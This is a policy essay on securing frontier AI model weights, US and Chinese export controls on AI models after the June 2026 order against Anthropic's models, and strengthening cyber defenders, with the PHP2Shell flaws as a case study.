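The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not define "adequate", but companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they do.

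The code asks a signatory to do three things:

1. Set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do.
2. Adopt measures that meet the goal. The code lists many, including a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks, outside security reviews and limits on how fast data can leave. A company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.
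3. Keep the protections in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

The code does not require any of RAND's levels by name. The attackers it requires every company to plan for match SL3 most closely, because a company has to plan for hostile states only if it expects them to attack. A frontier developer could hardly deny expecting such an attack, but it would still decide how capable an attacker it should be able to resist, and the Commission can challenge that decision.

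The United States has no federal security standard for model weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow plans for protecting unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard. In a legislative framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed counting any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. The California and New York laws count such a theft only if somebody gets hurt.

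Legislators could begin with less than a full standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights and their training. The government could then base stricter rules on these protections as models became more capable.

### Cost and lost research speed

Critics worry that strong security would slow research. Thiergart, who wants companies to reach SL5, agrees that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce their productivity too much. American security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its engineers are not US citizens, and few of them want to move to a remote data centre. Among the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive, but disagreed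 with the others about whether it was worth it.

A company and the public might disagree about whether stronger security is worth slower research. Suppose SL4 would slow a developer's research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would wipe out its six-month lead over its rivals. For the company, SL4 is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). A company that expected a reduction of 10 points would sensibly decline. But the public would also suffer from whatever the thief did with the model, so it might want the company to adopt SL4 even for a 10-point reduction.

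A law that applied to all American developers would stop them from losing ground to one another, though not to Chinese developers. Governments could also pay some of the cost. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a high level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Nobody yet has good public figures for the slowdown. Anthropic's prototype is useful here because *Previous goals* lists the effect on productivity among the things it was meant to measure. If the company published the results, legislators could replace the 10% in this example with a measured figure.

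### Can any company keep out a top state?

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Foreign and criminal hackers have broken into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which invest heavily in security. A determined state can also keep trying. If a company had a 95% chance of defeating each of 20 independent attempts, it would still have a 64% chance of failing to stop at least one.

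This objection counts strongly against relying on SL5 but only weakly against requiring SL4. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year that SL4 should stop, each costing up to $10 million. They can run only a handful that would take SL5 to stop, with budgets of up to $1 billion. A company that moved from SL3 to SL4 would therefore force a state to make the theft one of its highest priorities and give up some other operation to attempt it. Smaller states and criminals might not be able to attempt it.

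Government help could make the higher security levels more realistic. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the government has stronger encryption equipment than private companies can normally buy, and could share intelligence or vet staff under classified contracts. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that regulators could draw on the same government expertise when they write security requirements. Such help would bring AI companies closer to the intelligence agencies, and would probably be hardest to arrange for the companies' foreign employees.

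The timetable is more worrying, because the SL5 Task Force hopes companies will be able to adopt its standard by 2028 or 2029, whereas Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate much of AI research as soon as early 2027. Even if Congress acted quickly, developers might spend a year or two protecting the most valuable models with defences they themselves consider too weak.

### Security by checklist

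A company can meet every requirement on a list and still be easy to steal from. RAND warned that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs, and said its security levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislature that copied the 2024 measures into law would be going against RAND's advice. The law would also miss the routes of attack that AI agents have opened since then.

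But if a framework is too flexible, companies can follow it in good faith and remain insecure. A list of measures works quite well at the lower levels, because experts agree on what belongs on it and the main danger at SL2 is that a company overlooks something ordinary. Experts agree on much less above SL3, so a law would do better to name the attackers that a company must withstand and have somebody try to break in. RAND's measures from SL3 upwards include simulated attacks by elite outside teams, and at SL4 the testers try to steal the weights. The European code already combines a goal with a list from which companies may depart, but it lacks a compulsory test in which government specialists try to steal the model using the methods of a hostile state.

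## The case for export controls on AI models

A developer that fully protects its weights from theft may still sell access to the model in almost any country. Supporters of export controls want the government to decide which foreigners get that access. They regard the most capable models as strategic goods, like missile parts or advanced chips, and think developers should need a government license to export them.

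Supporters of export controls start with what the models can do. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A hostile government could use such a model to attack old banking software or a power grid. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) opposes export controls but accepts that a model like this could give an enemy "real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems" if its safeguards failed.

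Controls could also give defenders more time to fix flaws before adversaries can find them. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the people who maintain that software can fix 200 a month. If adversaries get a comparable model after two months, 600 of those flaws will remain, but after five months none will. A licence can leave the model with American defenders while keeping it from foreign attackers, whereas a ban on release would deny it to both. But this benefit depends on the maintainers being able to use the model, and many of them live outside the United States.

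### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Companies apply to BIS for licences, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments help review the applications. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

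The law covers more than crates leaving a port:

- An export means sending or taking an item out of the United States, including electronically.
- A reexport means sending it on from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer means passing it to a new user, or putting it to a new use, within the same foreign country.
- A deemed export means releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

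A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens controlled files in San Francisco, her employer has, under the law, exported them to Canada.

BIS usually makes rules for everyone, but it can also send one company a private letter requiring a licence for a particular item or customer. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to ask for public comments. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

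### From chips to model weights

Until recently, the United States controlled AI almost entirely through hardware. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. Chips suit export controls because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, very few companies can make them, and inspectors can count them.

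On 15 January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended chip licensing to most of the world and covered model weights for the first time. The weight controls applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, as the European code of practice later did. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies could usually hold controlled weights without applying for a licence.

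Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* predicted that Donald Trump's administration would keep enough of the rule that companies should prepare for it. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its duties were due to begin. The administration promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS never enforced the old rule, but did not formally remove it until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. None of the new controls that BIS announced there covers model weights.

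The administration had meanwhile relaxed the chip controls themselves by allowing limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them, Graylin and Rosenwasser report, because it wanted demand to go to Chinese chipmakers. The November rule moves in the other direction. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and makes two main changes:

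1. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if the seller knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.
2. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. American companies are exempt if they file reports.

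The first change addresses a gap in the rules, under which a Chinese company that could not buy chips could rent them in Malaysia. BIS closed the gap by requiring a licence for the chips, which do cross a border. When a model running on servers in Virginia answers questions from Toronto, no object crosses the border that could be licensed. Much of the legal dispute about the June order comes from this difference.

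Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a failure. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years as the controls tightened, perhaps because the controls forced Chinese companies to build cheaper systems. But this does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how quickly the gap would have narrowed without them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

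On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners who used it to defend their systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

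The two sides describe the next few days differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the affair a misunderstanding over a few minor, previously known flaws.

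At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter's formal ground was the danger of the models reaching foreign military intelligence services, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details.

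The order applied only to foreigners, but both models went offline for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and knowing their location would not have helped, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Even if a check had stopped 99% of foreigners, a million would have got through if 100 million had tried, and each could have been a violation.

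### Did the jailbreak justify the order?

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could still get from other models whatever help they lost when Fable was removed.

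These tests are strong evidence about the particular flaws in the report but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a method that exposes something harmless in one case might expose something worse in another. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. But the government did not publish any findings of its own in response. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him, he said that the evaluators worked elsewhere in the Commerce Department, at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

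Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

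Some critics suspected a different motive. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, publicly celebrated the June order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, was less sympathetic to the company. He said that "eventually a government takes you at your word", pointing out that Anthropic had itself described its technology as extremely dangerous.

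### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It allowed a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under export controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

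Commerce lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The public had been without it for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), after having it for only three.

By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government tests. These promises, none of which federal law required, probably gave the government more than the filter did.

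In the same fortnight, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to officials. No law required OpenAI to get the government's approval, but the company said it had limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. Axios reported 12 days later, on 8 July, that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

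### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the act requires for such controls. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter used it to restrict Britons and Canadians too, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

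Both provisions also require that something be exported. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things that might count as the export: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model. He finds the order's legal basis plausible, but strongest for the weights.

If the weights are a controlled technology, copying them to a server in another country is clearly an export, and letting a foreign engineer handle them in California is probably a deemed export. Customers of a hosted model, however, never receive its weights. A control limited to weights would therefore not have affected Fable's foreign users, but it would have kept the weights from some of the researchers who could fix the model's safeguards. It could also make it harder to recruit foreign engineers, who make up as much as 70% of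 technical staff at the leading laboratories, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

A model's answers do cross the border, and an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled hacking tool. This is the most promising argument for regulating dangerous answers, but it does not fit the June order well. The letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and it did not say which controlled items the answers would help to build. Most of Fable's answers were about things like spreadsheets and essays and had nothing to do with hacking.

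That leaves access, which the order restricted. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still has them on its website. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release of it. A person who types a question into Fable sees an answer but learns nothing about the model's code or design, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release.

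Commerce could reply that access to a model reveals more than it seems to because of distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using to copy its models' abilities. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software, which people write as source code and computers run as object code. With enough work, an engineer can recover much of the source code from the object code, yet the regulations say that giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not turn a model's answers into a controlled release.

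The comparison is persuasive, though distillation may be easier than reverse engineering a large program. Even if a court accepted Commerce's argument, it would support a rule against customers who collect very large numbers of answers, but not a licence requirement for ordinary uses, such as a Canadian lawyer summarising a contract.

Congress does not seem to think that BIS already has this power. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted American technology, but it has not become law. A pending bill is only modest evidence of what an existing law means, since legislators sometimes pass bills to remove a doubt, but this one is consistent with BIS's own opinions.

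Commerce would probably have done no better under sanctions law. The Treasury already bars Americans from supplying some cloud services to Russia, but the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may fall under that exemption.

The courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, and federal courts generally do not rule on disputes that have ended. Legion could reply that the government might impose similar controls again and that each episode would end before a court could act. But the 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, which leaves Legion mainly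 with a claim that the government broke the Constitution or went beyond what Congress allowed.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, and programmers challenged the rules as a limit on free speech. The government largely gave up those controls in 2000, and a federal appeals court held that year that source code is protected speech. Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech too, but recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

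### The argument over unofficial licensing

Trump's executive order on AI, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, said it created no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created one anyway. Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it. *What Should Be Done*, a post published on 26 June 2026 by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

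The evidence for this is good but partly circumstantial. OpenAI agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6, without being ordered to, two weeks after the government took a competitor's best models off the market. Altman's comments suggest that he agreed reluctantly. In July, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The request to OpenAI also counts against the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon.

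Kessler defended the method as well as the result. He said that an "is informed" letter does not need the agreement of the other departments that review licence applications, and that he did not believe more regulation means more national security. His argument has some merit, given how long Representative Burlison expects a regulation to take. Both companies had their models on general sale again within three weeks, which is faster than most licensing systems work and far faster than a lawsuit.

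But officials could also abuse the power to act this quickly. The Center for American Progress imagines them secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election while denying a new model to the Democrats. No public rule would forbid this. An investor in one AI company could also gain if officials delayed a competitor's release. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

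Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Members of both parties raised the issue with Kessler. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

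### Could a licence keep a model from an adversary?

R Street, a free-market think tank, doubts that export controls can work on hosted software. Inspectors can check a chip's serial number in a warehouse, but a customer abroad can open an account for a hosted model with an email address and make the connection appear to come from the United States. An American can also ask the model a question and forward the answer abroad.

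AI companies could fix some of this by checking customers' identity, as banks already do, and asking for a passport before giving anyone their most capable model. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the order to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Commerce sent the same letter again, Anthropic might be able to keep the model running for Americans.

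Nationality checks would stop honest foreigners more reliably than spies. A nurse in Leeds and her hospital's security team would lose access to the model, while an intelligence service could buy a stolen identity or pay an American to open an account. Approving organisations one at a time and letting their foreign employees work normally, as in Lutnick's second letter, is more promising. This is practical for a model like Mythos 5, which has a few hundred institutional users, but it would not be practical for a product like Fable, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

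The bureau's capacity is another constraint. S&P Global reports that the bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. As of July, it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

R Street also worries about the lesson allies drew in June, when governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own networks lost access overnight. At the time, Washington was allowing more advanced chips to go to China. Ball thought this combination absurd, and it is hard to defend as a single strategy, because an adversary can use chips to train its own model, while a friendly government that loses a hosted model is less well defended.

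Foreign competitors saw an opportunity in the American order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these releases as responses to the order. Training a model takes months, so the order can have changed little that week besides the advertising. Its effect on foreign governments' choice of models to build on could last much longer. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that, for models whose weights are already public, export controls can work only at other chokepoints.

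### Replacing private letters with a public rule

China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the country's commerce and science ministries, lists 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public had a month to comment, but companies have had to register exports of these technologies since the day of the announcement. Registration covers selling a technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreign company.

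Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Existing open models would be exempt, and companies that publish new ones would get automatic licences. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that the draft separates transferring a technology from providing a service, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. Unlike the June order, a rule like that would distinguish between moving a large model's weights abroad, which would require a licence, and using the model to answer a foreigner's question, which might not.

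The United States could also publish a rule without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and list models with those features in a temporary control category. Developers could then tell in advance whether their models needed a licence, and officials could not easily treat similar models differently. BIS would still have trouble applying such a rule to hosted models unless Congress gave it power over remote access.

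BIS would also have to choose the features well. A company can count a model's parameters exactly, but the number is a poor guide to how well the model hacks, because better training can make a smaller model more dangerous than a larger one. The 2025 rule measured the computing power used in training, which has the same weakness. A threshold based on hacking tests would work better. BIS would then need somebody to test each model before its release, as supporters of advance regulation already propose, and the results would be as relevant to American customers as to foreign ones.

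## The case for strengthening defenders instead of restricting models

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think limits like the June order against Anthropic "can only ever be a temporary solution". In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), they point out that OpenAI was already close behind Anthropic and that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 may be about as good at hacking. If attackers will get capable models anyway, the lasting remedy is to reduce the weaknesses they can exploit.

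### Why AI could favour defenders

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to search a program for flaws, but the program's maker can search before releasing it. The maker can also fix a flaw for everyone who installs a single update, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Mozilla tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the code of its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in a single release in April 2026. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users get such fixes without doing anything.

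Searching for flaws first helps most if the maker's model is at least as good as the attacker's. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and the maker's model has a 90% chance of finding each one. It will miss two on average and has only a 12% chance of finding all 20 (0.9²⁰), while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. But an attacker with the same model will mostly find flaws the maker has already fixed, while an attacker with a better model may well find the two the maker missed.

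### Early access for defenders

Anthropic followed this reasoning in April when it held Mythos Preview back from the public and started Project Glasswing. The project gave the model to companies that could use it to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. Assured (2026), a British company, lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the members. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

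At the launch, Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws and that more than 99% of them remained unfixed. The maintainers had had little time to act by then, so the figure doesn't measure how well the project eventually worked. But it shows how far AI can get ahead in finding flaws while people still have to write and check the fixes.

OpenAI's counterpart, Patch the Planet, concentrates on open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Ji and Lohn welcome both programmes but doubt that AI companies will do enough by themselves. The companies have some reason to help, because they want good publicity and secure software for their own use. Ji and Lohn think that coordinating the country's defence and helping victims recover should remain the government's job. They criticise the federal government for cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security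 Agency (CISA), which would do much of this work.

Project Glasswing also shows that helping defenders can require restricting models. Its members had a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Giving defenders early access therefore means accepting some restriction, at least for a few months, even if the company imposes it voluntarily.

### The collective-defence letter

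On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter later had more than 150 signatories, including major banks and Hugging Face, TechInformed reports.

OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks every organisation to treat its worst weaknesses as urgently as a break-in already under way. It asks security companies to give operators of critical infrastructure hands-on help and to measure their success partly by how quickly they contain attacks. It also asks governments to pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act, and AI companies to provide model access, training and "significant funding".

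Ciaran Martin reports that James Lyne, who runs the security training organisation SANS, welcomed much of the letter but thought it contained too little about who would do the work and how. This criticism is mostly fair, because the letter divides the work among broad groups without committing any signatory to a sum of money, a number of staff or a date. A water company with one technician could read in it that help should exist and still not know whom to call.

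Ciaran Martin accepts that many leaders of AI companies are sincere, but complains that they keep releasing products that cause problems and then writing letters asking others to deal with the consequences.

The UK government told business leaders in an open letter that they should defend against AI-driven attacks with the same steps it already recommended for ordinary ones. If so, organisations mainly lack the people and money to follow advice they have had for years. Harrow Billing, for instance, did not need advice from a frontier model to know that it should install its updates.

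### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a free programming language, runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a two-month audit of PHP's code, which had to focus on the most critical parts because the budget was limited, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) by The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language.

One of two flaws that researchers later named PHP2Shell came to light around the time of that audit. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), nobody fixed it because there was no known way to take over a server with it, and every possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation has since called the delay a structural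 failure (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

AI-assisted audits found dangerous flaws in PHP. Calif, a security firm, produced a working attack while examining PHP as part of Patch the Planet, and reported the flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and two other security firms, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws.

The fix took another ten weeks. The developers had to correct the mistake everywhere it occurred in the code, and then other organisations had to package the result. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project publishes only source code, which distributors such as Debian and Red Hat turn into the software that people install. These distributors received the fix in advance and promised to keep it secret until an agreed time. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies, and firms such as Cloudflare prepared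 filters to protect sites that would be slow to update.

The foundation had planned to publish on 22 October but brought the release forward by a day after rumours appeared on social media on the 19th and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who spread the news had not known about the restrictions.

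On the morning of the 21st, a distributor called Chainguard published the fix more than six hours before everyone else. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, rejects those reports. But other evidence of early attacks soon appeared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. This partly supports Lorenc's concern, but Chainguard's release protected only its own customers and let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited.

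Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, Greig reports. The wave of break-ins many people expected did not follow. By 26 October, decoy servers run by a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoys set up to be easy targets. Nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation, and the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim to have linked one to the flaws.

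Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The small amount of known damage does not settle the question, because the emergency updates and filters may have prevented more. Luck also helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the advance coordination but notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased attack that works reliably on ordinary servers. If a criminal had developed the same attack in September, the coordination would have been too slow.

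The episode is good evidence for giving defenders capable AI. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and a rule that kept strong models from Calif might have left them there. But the episode also gives some support to limits on models, since the defenders took ten weeks to fix the flaws after they were reported.

### Why fixes do not reach everyone

The fix protected only the servers whose owners installed it. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Of these, at least 758,000 used versions that the project no longer updates, and only 85,000 used the newest version available before the emergency release. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive the fix.

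Some of the owners may not know that they use PHP. Sanabria, a security analyst, notes that PHP also runs the control pages of 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and office equipment. He considers these low-risk as long as strangers cannot reach them over the internet.

The number of servers still exposed after t days is roughly

E = N + (M − N) × 2^(−t ÷ h)

where M is the number of vulnerable servers, N is the number whose owners never update and h is the number of days in which half of the other owners do. Suppose there are a million servers, half of them never get the fix, and h is seven days. If criminals have a working attack after two weeks, they can use it on 625,000 servers.

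If AI helped the diligent owners update twice as fast, h would fall to three and a half days, and about 531,000 servers would still be exposed after two weeks. Persuading or helping a quarter of the negligent owners to update at the original speed would leave the same number exposed at that point. It would also do more in the long run, since 375,000 servers would remain exposed a year later instead of 500,000.

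Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, hopes that AI will eventually install urgent fixes automatically without interrupting a website. For now, he told Fortune, AI has made attacks cheaper without speeding up the defence (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*). Automatic updates would suit a website better than a power station, where a faulty fix could do as much harm as an attacker. Ji and Lohn stress that such systems are fragile and understaffed, and have to run continuously.

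Finding more flaws with AI could even slow the important fixes. Ciaran Martin reports that some security teams feel overwhelmed by flaws that hardly matter. Two days after the emergency release, the PHP project announced another flaw that affected only unusual configurations. It sensibly left the fix for a routine release, due on 19 November according to The Hacker News, and recommended changing a setting in the meantime.

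Legal duties can get some owners to act when advice does not. On 26 October, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the PHP flaws within three days, but it has no power to order a private firm like Harrow to do the same.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has put duties on the makers of software instead. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. The maker must:

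- assess the product's security risks, and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws
- keep a list of the main software components inside it
- fix flaws without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years
- report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available

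Under the act's timetable, the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The act places lighter duties and no fines on nonprofits that support open-source projects for commercial use, such as the PHP Foundation. A company that sells a router containing PHP is responsible for the whole router. It must check the components it uses and report any flaw it finds to the people who maintain that component. This gives the company some reason to help PHP's developers, who would otherwise do the work for it unpaid.

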